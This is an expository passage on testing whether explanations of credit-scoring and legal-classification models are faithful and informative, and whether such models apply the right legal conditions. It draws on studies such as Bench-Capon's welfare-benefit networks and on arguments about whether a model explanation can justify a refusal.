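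An explanation can pass both of these tests and still be false, because a faulty method may give the same wrong answer every time. To find out whether the named factors really mattered, the reviewer has to take them away. Suppose s(x) is how strongly the model supports the refusal of file x, and R is the set of factors that the explanation names. The two usual measures are

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

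sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R)

Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the real reasons should weaken the case for refusal. If it is low, the model can reach the same result without the named factors. Sufficiency should be low, despite its name, because the real reasons should support the refusal on their own. If it is high, the model also relied on something the explanation leaves out.

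A credit model cannot score a file with blanks, so the reviewer fills them with averages from a reference group. For the refused loan, s can be the number of points the applicant falls short of 100, which is 20 for the real file. The table shows the test results for the two lists of reasons the lender could send, each tested with averages from the reference group used to produce it.

| | People just above the pass mark | All applicants |
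|---|---|---|
| Top two factors | Payment record, length of residence | Income, payment record |
| Total with both raised to the average | 80 + 18 + 10 = 108 | 80 + 18 + 12 = 110 |
| Comprehensiveness | 20 − (−8) = 28 | 20 − (−10) = 30 |
| Total with only those two kept | 25 + 20 + 10 + 18 = 73 | 22 + 20 + 14 + 30 = 86 |
| Sufficiency | 20 − 27 = −7 | 20 − 14 = 6 |

Both lists pass, because replacing the factors on either list turns the refusal into an approval, and keeping only those factors still leads to a refusal. The sufficiency of −7 means that the two factors alone favour refusal more strongly than the whole file does, because the applicant's low debt had counted towards approval. But the lists put different reasons first, and the test doesn't show which list the lender should send.

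The test is also easy to pass. If the lender named income and level of debt, raising both to the average of all applicants would bring the total to exactly 100 and reverse the refusal, even though the applicant lost only two points on debt. The size of the change is more useful than whether the decision reverses, since this pair scores 20 for comprehensiveness and the pair in the table scores 30. But on a scorecard, comprehensiveness is just the sum of the shortfalls, so the pair with the largest shortfalls always scores highest if the reviewer uses the lender's own reference group. A reviewer learns more by using a different group. With the averages of all applicants, replacing payment record and length of residence gives only 96 points, and the applicant is still refused.

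For models that read text, the reviewer blanks out words instead. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, trained a model to predict which human rights violations people had alleged in cases before the European Court of Human Rights. They then trained a second version with a penalty intended to reduce stereotyping. Accuracy and the differences between demographic groups barely changed. But when they kept only the 5% of words that SHAP ranked highest, the sufficiency score worsened in all five training runs, from an average of 0.128 to 0.170. A penalty on randomly paired words had much the same effect. A lender that retrains its model should therefore test the explanations again, even if the model performs as well as before.

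These scores may be misleading. For the ordinary model, sufficiency was about 0.13 whether El Kacemi and colleagues kept 1%, 5% or 10% of the words. Keeping ten times as many important words should have improved the score, so it may largely measure how the model reacts to an almost blank text. Replacing single facts in a loan file causes a similar problem when it produces an applicant who could not exist.

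### When the tests disagree

An explanation can score well on comprehensiveness and badly on sufficiency, or the reverse. Model A, described earlier, deducts 20 points only from applicants who have both missed a payment and moved recently. If a letter names only the missed payment, its comprehensiveness is perfect, because removing the missed payment restores all 20 points. But the letter fails the sufficiency test completely, because Model A deducts nothing for a missed payment alone. The reverse applies to the family whose assets and home each ruled them out of public housing. An explanation naming only their assets would pass the sufficiency test but fail on comprehensiveness, because they would still have been refused because of their home.

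A third measure, infidelity, tests the numbers instead of the list. The reviewer changes some facts, uses the attributions to predict how far the score will move, and compares the prediction with the actual movement:

infidelity = average of (predicted change − actual change)²

Under model A, each fault has an attribution of −10, so correcting the missed payment should add 10 points. It actually adds 20, so the squared error is 100. Model B deducts 10 points for each fault separately, so the same prediction is exactly right. Infidelity therefore distinguishes the two models, even though their attributions are identical.

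*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* proves that any two of these three measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. It attributes the conflict to ambiguity in the explanations, because a list of factors does not specify how they relate to the decision. A lender that lists "payment record" could mean that the refusal depended on the payment record, or that the payment record was enough for a refusal. The reviewer knows what to test once the lender says which it means.

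This is persuasive, and it leaves US lenders to decide whether a principal reason must be necessary for the refusal or sufficient for it. The CFPB withdrew its two circulars on AI in 2025, and the remaining official comments do not settle the question. According to the paper, the notices are meant to help people correct errors and to discourage discrimination. An applicant looking for an error needs to know what the refusal depended on, which comprehensiveness tests. A regulator who suspects that the lender has left something out would learn more from sufficiency.

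A lender should not invent a measure on which its own method is bound to score well. Nair and colleagues' procedure at Wells Fargo names the factors with the largest Shapley values. The same paper shows that this is equivalent to choosing, from all lists of the same length, the one with the highest correlation between the share of the named factors that a reviewer has replaced and how much the case for refusal has weakened. A high correlation would therefore not be independent evidence that the bank had named the right factors.

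### Scrambling the model

For the fourth test, the reviewer shuffles the outcomes of the old loans, so that "repaid" and "defaulted" no longer match the right borrowers, and trains a new model on them. If the refused applicant gets nearly the same explanation from this useless model, the explanation reflects the file or the method more than anything the real model learned.

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) gives an early example. It compares a classifier trained on breast cancer data to 96% accuracy with the same kind of classifier trained on random labels. The SHAP explanations of the two were hard to tell apart. SHAP may still have calculated the values correctly for each model, but a reader cannot infer from a sensible-looking chart of attributions that the model has learned anything about cancer or credit.

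### Comparing methods and models

Finally, the reviewer can explain the same refusal with a different method. Bordt and colleagues applied four methods to one person's result from a model with 12 factors. The most common version of SHAP gave a lot of weight to the first factor, while a method based on counterfactuals gave the most weight to the ninth. On German credit data, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person.

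The methods can disagree in this way without any of them being wrong, because they answer different questions. The lender must therefore say in the letter which question the explanation answers. Agreement is more useful. Payment record is on both lists for the example loan, so the lender can name it with more confidence than income or length of residence.

The reviewer can also keep the method and change the model. In the 2022 experiments, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94% of their predictions about diabetes patients, but SHAP explained the same prediction differently for each model. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a boosted tree on the German data also worked for logistic regression. An explanation can therefore be accurate for the lender's model yet still depend on an almost arbitrary choice between equally good models.

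*SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) found that, on credit card data from Taiwan, different models agreed fairly well on which factors were strongest and weakest, but the order of those in the middle often differed. The first reason in a notice is therefore likely to be more consistent across models than the third or fourth, although the applicant sees them all in the same list.

### What the applicant can work out

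Applicants have only the letter, with no access to the model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026, revised from a version first posted in 2025) examines what someone in that position can conclude from an explanation.

They begin with F, the set of all models that the lender might be using, as far as the applicant knows. When the applicant learns their score of 80, they can rule out every model that would have given them a different score. The remaining models are F_predict. The explanation narrows these to F_explain, the models that would also have produced that explanation. The question is whether this reveals anything about how the lender treats other people. If S is a random sample of other applicants, the explanation is informative when

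Pr( F_explain on S ⊊ F_predict on S ) > 0

This means that for at least some samples, the explanation rules out scores that were possible before. For example, if the applicant knows that the model is linear, they can calculate anybody's score from their own score and the slope for each factor. But they can't infer anything about the rest of the model from the slope at one point if the model might also contain tiny wiggles.

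Günther and colleagues prove similar results for several kinds of explanation:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model might be | Informative if the applicant knows that |
|---|---|---|
| Slope (gradient) | Any smooth function, even one with a limit on its steepness | Both the slope and how fast it changes have a limit |
| SHAP, marginal method | A decision tree of any depth, or an additive model built from such trees | The model is a tree of limited depth |
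| A counterfactual that need not be the nearest | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The model is a tree of limited depth |
| The nearest counterfactual | None of the types they studied | The model is a tree, or a continuous function |
| Anchor: a rule, with the share of people fitting it who get the same result | A tree of any depth, if the rule has exceptions | The rule has no exceptions, or the tree has limited depth |

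SHAP compares the applicant with a whole group, but its values depend only on the group's average score and on files that share at least one exact value with the applicant, such as the same income to the cent. A deep enough tree can give everyone else any scores without affecting those files. The applicant therefore cannot rule out that someone with almost the same file got the loan. Collecting other refused applicants' letters would not help, because the theorem also holds for any finite number of explanations.

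The nearest counterfactual is better because it guarantees that no file closer to the applicant's would have been approved. But the search programs that lenders use rarely guarantee that they have found the nearest one.

The theorems assume that every fact is continuous, so that two people almost never share an exact value. Loan files only partly meet this assumption, because they contain many counts and yes-or-no answers, such as whether someone has a property loan, on which thousands of people match. The definition also classes an explanation as uninformative if it makes some models much less likely without ruling any out.

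In another respect the definition is lenient, because an explanation counts as informative if it rules out even a single pattern of scores. For trees with at most K levels, the proof considers about 2ᴷ other applicants, which is over a billion for a tree with 30 levels. An explanation could be informative in this sense but have no practical use. Günther and colleagues accept this and call informativeness necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation. They also accept that uninformative explanations can help developers find faults. The theorems are most relevant to a borrower who treats the letter as a guide to how the lender would judge a different application.

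### When the lender chooses the explanation

Bordt and colleagues had already argued that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable for refused loans, largely because of the lender's incentives. A lender that expects a complaint would prefer an explanation that is hard to contest, whereas a developer looking for a bug wants the most accurate one available.

This matters more because, according to Bordt and colleagues, a complex model's decisions have no single correct explanation. The lender chooses the method, its settings, the reference data and the model itself, and experts could defend many different choices. The lender can therefore pick an explanation that suits it without stating anything false, and a court would struggle to show that the choice was wrong. Developers can also deliberately build models that yield misleading explanations.

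They add that a regulator with access to the model would not need the lender's explanations, because it could run the model and test directly for discrimination. They conclude that if lawmakers are unwilling to give lenders so much discretion, they should require models that people can read. They expected such models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research that had tested this where the parties' interests conflict.

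The claim about incentives is convincing, and Sudjianto and Burakov's later results on reference groups support it. But the claim that nobody can judge whether an explanation is correct goes too far. For example, the statement "Raising your payment record and length of residence to the average of people who narrowly qualified would have given you 108 points" is either true or false. Regulators could reduce the lender's discretion by requiring such statements and fixing the reference group in advance.

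Testing the model directly cannot replace giving applicants individual reasons, because it would not reveal a wrong fact in an applicant's file, such as somebody else's missed payment. The applicant is the person most likely to spot such an error.

### Explanation cards

The explanation card, which Günther and colleagues propose in a separate paper, answers both criticisms to some extent. The lender adds statements to the letter about where the explanation holds, so the applicant no longer has to guess how regular the model is. For a counterfactual, these can include three guarantees:

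- **Monotonicity:** going further than the advice does no harm. If the applicant needs savings of €1,000, having €2,000 is also enough.
- **Stability of the counterfactual:** the applicant would still be approved if other facts changed within stated limits, such as their age rising by two years.
- **Stability around the input:** people whose files are similar to the applicant's are also refused, and the same change would get them approved.

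The second guarantee gives every fact a lower limit l and an upper limit u, such that f(x) ≥ t for every file x within those limits, where f is the score and t is the cut-off. Günther and colleagues prove that either kind of stability, unlike monotonicity alone, makes a counterfactual informative even if the model could be any continuous function.

The example uses a decision tree trained on Deutschmark-era German credit data. The card advises a refused applicant to open a savings account and put 100 DM in it. It says this will work as long as the applicant keeps more than that in savings and does not open a checking account. It adds that housing and other loans make no difference, but a new job might. An ordinary counterfactual would have included only the 100 DM. The warning about the checking account also reveals a strange feature of the model, which the applicant could ask the lender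 to defend.

A card for SHAP lists how much each attribution varies among similar people. The prediction equals the sum of the attributions plus a constant, so if each attribution varies by no more than a known tolerance, the prediction can vary by no more than the sum of the tolerances. This makes the explanation informative if the tolerances are small enough, but the applicant may not learn much from it. Suppose the model gives the applicant a 0.6 probability of repaying, the lender requires 0.7, and the tolerances add up to 0.3. Similar people could score anywhere between 0.3 and 0.9. That satisfies the theorem, but the applicant could not tell whether those people would get the loan.

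The lender still writes the card, so its incentives have not changed, but a regulator with access to the model can check the card's claims. A single refused application within the stated limits would disprove a guarantee, whereas a bare list of factors gives the regulator nothing so definite to test.

How hard it is to guarantee an explanation depends mostly on the model, and it is easiest for the models that need a guarantee least. In a decision tree, the lender can read the limits off the branch that leads to approval, which is how Günther and colleagues obtained them. A neural network has no such branches. The lender could test thousands of files within the limits, but the model might still refuse one that wasn't tested. The SHAP card in the paper, for a model of heart disease, has this weakness because it relies on the 50 most similar patients.

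Lenders would also need a different card for each method and each use, although they could fill in a template automatically for each applicant. The limits might be so narrow that no real person could stay within them, in which case honest lenders would use the card to warn the applicant not to rely on the advice. Günther and colleagues have not yet tested whether applicants understand the cards or draw fewer wrong conclusions from them.

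## Checking that the model relies on the legally right grounds

A lender can show that its explanations accurately describe its model even if the model decides on the wrong grounds. An accurate explanation may reveal this, but only if somebody compares it with the law. People are least likely to make that comparison when the model's decisions are nearly always right, even though such a model can still fail to apply every legal condition.

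### An invented welfare benefit

The computer scientist Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, showed this with a fictional benefit that paid pensioners' costs of visiting a spouse in hospital. A claimant had to meet six conditions:

- be of pensionable age, 60 for a woman and 65 for a man;
- have paid contributions in at least four of the last five years;
- be married to the patient;
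- not be absent from the UK;
- have no more than £3,000 in capital;
- live within 50 miles of the hospital if the patient was an in-patient, or further away if the patient was an out-patient.

Bench-Capon had written the rules, so there was no doubt about which ones a network ought to have found, as there would have been with real law. A program generated 2,400 claims for training, half of which met all six conditions. It made each of the others fail a chosen condition, with an equal number for each condition, and filled in the remaining facts at random. Each claim contained 12 relevant facts and 52 irrelevant ones.

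Bench-Capon trained three neural networks, with one, two and three hidden layers (layers of calculation between the input and the result). On 2,000 new claims, they were right 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75% of the time.

Bench-Capon then tested the age condition separately, using claims that met the other five conditions and varying the claimant's age from 0 to 100. The networks with one and two hidden layers approved claimants of almost any age, even small children. The third network used age and sex to some extent, but it approved people who were far too young and set the age thresholds for men and women 15 years apart instead of five. It was also the least accurate of the three. All three networks treated the distance condition as met whatever the distance.

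### How high accuracy hides a missing condition

Most of the ineligible claims failed several conditions at once, so a network could reject them without checking all six. Bench-Capon calculated the effect for 1,200 ineligible claims, 200 designed to fail each condition, assuming that each of the other conditions also fails half the time by chance. A network that checks only whether the claimant is married to the patient rejects the 200 claims designed to fail that condition and half of the other 1,000, or 700 in all. A network that checks four conditions rejects the 800 claims designed to fail them and 375 of the other 400 (200 + 100 + 50 + 25), because each check rejects half of the claims still left. It wrongly approves only 25 claims out of 2,400 in total.

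The last column of the table adds the accuracy of the same networks if every ineligible claim failed exactly one condition.

| Conditions checked | Ineligible claims rejected, of 1,200 | Accuracy on all 2,400 claims | Accuracy if each ineligible claim fails only one condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 79.2% | 58.3% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 91.7% | 66.7% |
| 3 | 1,125 | 96.9% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 1,175 | 99.0% | 83.3% |

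When Bench-Capon tested the real networks on claims that failed only one condition, their accuracy fell to between 72% and 77%. That is below 83.3%, so the networks had probably not fully learned the other four conditions either. The errors affect people whose claims depend on a single condition, which are the claims people are most likely to dispute.

Bench-Capon then retrained the networks on claims that failed only one condition. The largest network never learned this data properly. The other two scored about 99% on the original test and 98% on the harder one, and their age thresholds for men and women now differed by the correct five years. But they wrongly approved women from 45 and men from 50, and their distance rule switched at about 40 miles instead of 50.

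Real claims may look more like the second training set, because people seldom apply for a benefit they have no chance of getting. Bench-Capon warns against relying on this, because someone who didn't already know the conditions couldn't tell which kind of data they had or build a better set.

### The experiment repeated

In *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) repeated the experiment with modern software and up to 50,000 training claims. They ran each version 50 times and built test sets in which only one condition could decide the claim. The table gives the average accuracy of the networks with one hidden layer.

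| Training claims | Ordinary test | Ineligible claims fail one condition | Only age and sex matter | Only distance and patient type matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary | 98.97% | 72.39% | 52.14% | 50.05% |
| 2,400 failing one condition at most | 96.13% | 90.51% | 86.40% | 85.77% |
| 50,000 ordinary | 99.80% | 80.98% | 60.22% | 64.44% |
| 50,000 failing one condition at most | 99.64% | 98.53% | 98.51% | 97.17% |

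Half the claims in the distance test were eligible, so a program that approved every claim would have scored 50%, the same as the first network. The networks learned more about both conditions from 2,400 well-chosen claims than from 50,000 ordinary ones. When Steging and colleagues removed the other four conditions and the irrelevant facts, the networks learned both remaining conditions almost perfectly. This suggests that the networks had missed these conditions because they could score well without them, not because the conditions were too difficult to learn.

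The same thing happened with real law. Under articles 6:162 and 6:163 of the Dutch Civil Code, a person who commits an unlawful act must repair the damage if the act can be imputed to them. An act can be imputed to a person if they were at fault, or if the law or common opinion makes them answerable for it. Steging and colleagues reduced the two articles to ten yes-or-no facts, which give 1,024 possible cases.

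Networks trained on 500 cases, covering about a third of the possibilities, got 98% to 99% of an ordinary test right. They also scored 91% to 94% on 128 cases that depended only on whether the act was imputable. But it was imputable in 112 of those cases, so a program that always answered yes would have scored 87.5%. In most of the other 16, the network with three hidden layers still ordered the person to pay. (Steging and colleagues put the share of wrong answers at 87.5%, although their accuracy figure implies about two thirds.)

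Readable models may have the same fault. *Arguments, rules and cases in law* (Steging, Renooij and colleagues, 2023) reviews other attempts to learn the welfare rules. One program produced a highly accurate set of rules that left out contributions, though a lawyer could at least notice the gap by reading them. In another project, an expert explained why the program had got certain claims wrong, and after six such explanations its rules were almost correct.

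### What SHAP and LIME revealed

Attributions only sometimes exposed the missing conditions. In *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij applied SHAP and LIME to the welfare networks. SHAP clearly indicated a problem with the network trained on 2,400 ordinary claims, since sex and patient type were not among the 20 most influential facts and distance ranked no higher than the irrelevant ones.

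For the network trained on 50,000 ordinary claims, SHAP gave high values to distance and patient type, as a lawyer would expect. Yet this network got only 64% of the distance test right. It used both facts but did not combine them as the rule requires, so the attributions may still have been faithful. LIME's results agreed with SHAP's in the cases that Steging and colleagues examined.

A lender that finds only proper factors at the top of its SHAP chart still doesn't know whether the model applies them properly. For example, "level of debt" could rank high in a model that counts debt against people with low incomes and in favour of people with high incomes.

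### Testing one condition at a time

Steging and colleagues turn the special test sets into a general method, which they compare to the way programmers test each part of a program separately. They would use it only on models that are already accurate, since there is little point in examining the grounds of a model that is often wrong. Suppose the municipal loan fund's statute required borrowers to live in the municipality, owe less than half their annual income, and be people who "can reasonably be expected to repay". The fund could proceed as follows:

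1. A lawyer lists the conditions, with any exceptions, and the facts that must not count.
2. For each condition, staff build files that clearly meet all the others and vary only the facts that matter to this one. For debt, they would include people who owe 49% and 51% of their income, at several levels of income.
3. They run the model and compare its answers with the law, counting wrong approvals and wrong refusals separately. A single accuracy figure could hide a problem, as it did with the Dutch cases.
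4. If the model fails, they add training files that fail only one condition, retrain it, and repeat every test with new files.

To check that the model does not rely on a forbidden fact such as national origin, the staff would change only that fact and see whether the result stays the same. This would catch direct use of national origin but not the use of a proxy such as length of residence, because the test would leave the proxy unchanged.

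The right answers for testing a model have to come from the law, because past decisions may be wrong, and an ordinary accuracy test based on them would reward the model for repeating their mistakes. Bench-Capon, in *The Need for Good Old Fashioned AI and Law*, cites a 2004 British parliamentary report that gave an error rate of 50% for one disability benefit. Courts also change their interpretation of the law, so even a decision that was correct when made may no longer be a good guide.

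If a lawyer can state a condition exactly, the fund could program it directly, and it probably should do so for residence and the debt limit. The tests are more useful if the fund has bought a finished model, or if the model has to find the relevant facts in letters and bank statements.

### When the law gives no exact rule

No formula can determine who "can reasonably be expected to repay". Lawyers call such terms open-textured, because courts settle their limits case by case. The fund could ask several lawyers to decide the test files independently, use only the files on which they agree, and let an official decide cases like those on which they disagree.

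Judging whether a passage supports a legal finding takes preparation. For *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), four legal experts worked through 12 pilot decisions to agree on how to judge passages from human rights cases. They assessed separately whether a passage supported finding a violation and whether it was enough to establish one, since a passage can do the first without the second.

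Precedents settle how a model should decide some cases, even when nobody has defined a legal term such as "reasonably". *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (Van Woerkom, 2025) studies the principle that a court must decide a new case for the same side as an earlier one if the new case is at least as strong for that side. Suppose a court has held that someone with a monthly income of €2,000 and one missed payment could reasonably be expected to repay. The fund can then test whether the model also approves people with higher incomes or no missed payments whose files are otherwise the same, because refusing any of them would conflict with the precedent.

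### How precedents rank reasons

Most new cases are stronger than a precedent in some respects and weaker in others. Since the 1980s, researchers in AI and law have built programs that model how lawyers argue about such cases. *Computational Models of Legal Argument*, by Bench-Capon, Atkinson and colleagues, describes HYPO, an influential early program for US trade secret disputes.

HYPO compares cases along dimensions, such as how carefully a company guarded its information. One end of the dimension favours the plaintiff and the other the defendant. The program then produces an argument in three steps:

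- One side cites a similar precedent that it would like the court to follow.
- The other side distinguishes the precedent by pointing to a relevant difference, or cites a counterexample.
- The first side replies, for instance by distinguishing the counterexample.

If the defendant cites a case in which the plaintiff had told 150 outsiders about the product, a plaintiff who told only seven can distinguish that case.

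HYPO's successor, CATO, uses 26 legal factors. Each is a typical pattern of facts that always favours the same side, unlike the factors on the loan scorecard. For example, "security measures" favours the plaintiff, and "disclosure in negotiations" favours the defendant. CATO also includes a reason why each factor counts. According to *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025), the reason for "disclosure in negotiations" is that the plaintiff "gave his property away". Such a reason is close to what the refused applicant asks for in the third question, but a SHAP value doesn't include one.

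A precedent shows which factors outweigh which. Bench-Capon and colleagues explain how Prakken and Sartor wrote precedents as rules in 1998. Suppose a court had ordered the municipal fund to lend to someone who had missed a payment but had little debt and a permanent job. The precedent would become:

- little debt and a permanent job → lend;
- missed payment → refuse;
- the first rule outranks the second.

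Suppose the refused applicant has little debt and a missed payment, but no permanent job. The fund can distinguish the precedent on that ground. CATO groups related factors under broader concerns, so the applicant could reply that a pension provides regular income just as a job does. Or the applicant might find that the earlier borrower was about to lose the job, which would cancel its value. If neither reply works, the fund can insist that the difference matters.

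Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, consider this kind of computational argument the best way to meet both the technical and legal demands for transparency. It matches what lawyers expect of reasons, but it only works once somebody has established which factors a case contains.

### Showing that a factor is present

Researchers call this step factor ascription, and the parties often disagree about it. Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Explaining Factor Ascription*, give the example of *Arco v. Chemcast*, a dispute over a type of grommet. A factor-based explanation would be that Arco lost because it had disclosed the information to outsiders, competitors knew it, and anyone could have worked it out from the product. But Arco had argued that its patent protected the design, so it needed to know why the court rejected that argument. The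 court did so because the patent described a recess that Chemcast's grommet did not have.

In *Emery v. Marcan*, the defendants had signed no confidentiality agreement. The court still found that they knew the information was confidential, because they had learned it as employees and owed their employer a duty of fidelity. Mumford and colleagues conclude that an explanation should show why each factor is present and why others are not.

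The same question arises in the loan case if somebody else with the same name missed the payment. The applicant may accept that a missed payment is a good reason to refuse a loan but deny having missed one. In other cases the facts are clear but it is uncertain how to classify them, for example whether a payment that arrived four days late counts as missed. If a court has treated a payment three days late as missed, the fund can cite that precedent here too.

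Language models can pick out legal factors in a text, but it is hard to know what they respond to. In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Zhang and Ashley (2026) ran three small models on short, specially written passages and trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. The classifiers detected almost perfectly whether each of CATO's 26 factors was present.

However, a classifier that used only words and pairs of words did nearly as well, so the models may have been responding to familiar phrases. That could matter in a real dispute, because CATO's factor for information that people could obtain by taking a product apart may share much of its vocabulary with the factor for a defendant who actually did so.

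### Letting a model find the factors

Mumford and colleagues propose that a language model read the case and decide which factors are present, and that rules written by legal experts then produce the decision. This resembles the concept bottleneck models described earlier, with legal rules in place of the final scorecard. Training would change only the language model, so it could not alter the legal rules.

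Boven, Behnke and Graus (2026), in *Machina Pauliana*, built a system of this kind for article 42 of the Dutch Bankruptcy Act. The article lets an insolvency practitioner undo certain transactions that harmed creditors, such as a director's purchase of the company car shortly before the company went bankrupt. Hand-written rules set out how the conditions fit together. A language model extracts the dates and other basic facts, then answers the open-textured questions with the help of similar cases from a collection of 846 judgments:

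- Was the transaction voluntary?
- Did it harm the creditors?
- Did the parties know, or should they have known, that it would?

Boven and colleagues tried three language models on ten cases, most of them from a law journal that publishes noteworthy judgments. The system reached the right result in six or seven. It did fairly well at judging whether the transaction was voluntary, but when a model answered yes to one of the questions about knowledge, it was right at most 16% of the time. Giving the models earlier judgments to read did not clearly improve the results. In one case, two models cited the same precedent for opposite conclusions.

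Ten difficult cases are too few to show how the system would perform on routine ones. But because the system separates the steps, Boven and colleagues could see that most of the trouble lay in one condition, which they could not have seen from the final result alone. The municipal fund could test such a system in the same way, by checking the rules against the statute and the choice of factors against files that lawyers have labelled.

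The division also creates a new risk that the written reasons may not match the grounds the rules applied. One model's explanation relied on a presumption that applies to transactions within a year before the bankruptcy, although the transaction took place in 2005 and the bankruptcy in 2009. The rules compared the dates and correctly rejected the presumption, but it remained in the explanation. A fund using such a system should therefore base its letters on the findings the rules used, not on the language model's commentary.

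## Whether an explanation of a model can justify a decision

The municipal loan fund can check its model against a statute that names the conditions for a loan. A private lender often has no such list. Its scorecard gives up to 25 points for length of residence, and it can tell the refused applicant that they earned 10. A sceptic would say that this does nothing to show that length of residence should count at all. The argument runs as follows:

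1. To justify a decision, the decision-maker must show that each factor it relied on was a proper ground.
2. An explanation method reports only how the model's output depends on its inputs.
3. The fact that the output depends on a factor does not show that the factor is a proper ground.
4. So an explanation of the model cannot justify the decision by itself.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to find fault with at least one of them.

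### What readers add to an explanation

Explanation methods only describe how a model behaves. Scorecard points, Shapley values and counterfactuals all show how the score would change if the facts were different.

Even so, descriptions have exposed bad models. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a model of pneumonia patients had learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of death. The pattern in the records was real, because patients with asthma watched their breathing, went to hospital sooner and got faster, closer care there. A hospital that relied on the model might have given them less care. In another case, LIME showed that a model for telling wolves from huskies relied mainly on snow in the background of the photographs.

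Selbst and Barocas point out that in both cases the explanation only named the factor. Readers used what they already knew about lungs or dogs to see that the factor was a bad one. This works when a factor is plainly right or wrong, but many factors are strange. If the hospital's model had relied on skin cancer instead of asthma, a doctor would not have known whether to dismiss the pattern or investigate it.

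People can also come up with an intuitive story too easily. While writing their article, Selbst and Barocas disagreed about which animal had been in the snow in the example of a classifier that used snow to tell wolves from huskies. They concluded that the story would have sounded just as convincing with the animals swapped.

An explanation can discredit a decision more easily than it can support one, because a single forbidden factor may be enough to show that a refusal was unjustified, while defending the refusal requires accounting for every factor that contributed to it.

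### Whether a reliable pattern is a reason

A lender could object that the sceptic asks too much. If recent movers default more often, the lender has a reason to consider a recent move when deciding whether to make a loan. Selbst and Barocas partly agree. They note that an employer's model can be clearly related to job performance if it predicts performance well, even when none of its factors has an obvious connection with the job. But they do not think accuracy is enough to settle whether a decision was fair.

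The objection is reasonable, and Germany's new scoring law also treats statistical relevance as a condition for using a factor. But the evidence for the pattern is in the records of old loans, and an explanation of the model does not contain it.

A pattern that really exists in the data may still be a poor reason for a decision. Suppose 8% of the lender's borrowers who had recently moved defaulted, compared with 4% of its other borrowers. The lender then compares people of the same age with otherwise similar files, and the gap shrinks to 0.2 percentage points. Length of residence still predicts default, but mostly because younger borrowers move more often. The lender would in effect be scoring age, which German law now bars from some scores.

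Sometimes the pattern reflects earlier choices by employers or lenders. In SCL's *Automated Decisions Based on Profiling* (2018), the lawyers Lokke Moerel and Marijn Storm give the example of a model trained on data about all primary school teachers in the Netherlands. The model would rate women as better qualified than men because most of the teachers are women.

Moerel and Storm think the debate about whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation leaves out a more basic duty. They argue that the regulation's accountability principle requires a company to be able to demonstrate that the correlations it uses are meaningful and unbiased, and therefore a legitimate justification for its decisions. If they are right, an EU lender needs evidence for its 25 points. A regulator could ask for that evidence, even though the lender may not have to send it to the applicant.

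The legal scholar Pauline Kim discusses a study in which employees who had installed their own web browser stayed longer in their jobs than those who used the one that came with the computer. Kim would make it unlawful to rely on such a pattern if it disadvantaged a protected group and nobody could sensibly explain it. James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich propose a similar rule for a model that selects job applicants by their taste in music. Courts would presume that the model was using musical taste as a proxy for membership of a protected group unless the employer showed otherwise.

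Selbst and Barocas object that a strange pattern may have a legitimate cause that nobody has thought of. They add that banning strange factors could do harm, because the model without them might disadvantage the same group even more.

### Asking how the lender built the model

Selbst and Barocas propose asking the people who built the model why its rules are what they are. Developers choose what to predict, which data to collect and which factors to try, all under pressure from costs, competitors and regulators. Selbst and Barocas want companies to record these choices, the options they rejected and their reasons.

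Their credit examples show how much an explanation of the model leaves out. One lender automatically refuses anyone with a predicted risk of default above 50%. A credit union sends everyone between 40% and 60% to a loan officer who may know them. A third company uses the same predictions to find people in poor areas who will accept a higher interest rate than their risk warrants. The explanation of each person's score could be identical at all three, but the third is exploiting its customers. This strongly supports the sceptic, because nobody could use an explanation of the score alone to tell a defensible decision from an indefensible one.

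Selbst and Barocas also imagine a lawsuit. A lender's model uses social media data, and black applicants sue because it refuses them more often. If the court asks the engineer why such data has anything to do with repayment, she can only answer that the data says so. With proper records, she could show that her team had tested the model with and without social media data, and that including it reduced the racial gap. Or she could show that more obvious facts would have worked as well but cost too much to collect. Selbst and Barocas don't claim that either answer should win the case, only that the court should hear it. (Regulation B no longer supports claims of this kind.)

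The company could publish these records in an impact statement, like those that US agencies have had to write since 1970 for projects that affect the environment, or keep them private until a court or regulator asked for them. The GDPR's data protection impact assessments are closer to the private version. A company must consult the data protection authority if its assessment indicates a high risk, but it doesn't have to publish the assessment.

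For the example loan, a useful record would show how many more loans went bad, and how many more people born abroad got loans, when the lender tried the scorecard without length of residence. That comes much closer to answering the applicant's third question than any list of points. The lender would still write the record itself, and it can use a careful record to defend a bad policy. But a lender that wrote the record before the applicant complained could not have tailored it to the complaint.

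### Whether every factor needs a defence

The law often does not require the decision-maker to defend each factor. A US lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against someone. Juries give no reasons, and the law relies on other restraints, such as making jurors deliberate together.

These rules settle what the decision-maker must say, but not whether its grounds are proper. They do suggest a weaker version of the sceptic's first premise. Since a private lender can generally refuse whom it likes, a "proper" ground might just be one that the law doesn't forbid. A complete and faithful list of factors would then provide most of the justification the lender needs, because anyone could compare it with the forbidden ones. But that comparison would miss proxies, such as length of residence standing in for national origin.

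In the EU, even the weaker version leaves a legal question open. Article 18(3) of the new Consumer Credit Directive, which Górski quotes, requires lenders to assess borrowers on relevant and accurate information about their income, expenses and "other financial and economic circumstances". Someone has to decide whether two years at the same address is an economic circumstance, and running the model again will not settle that.

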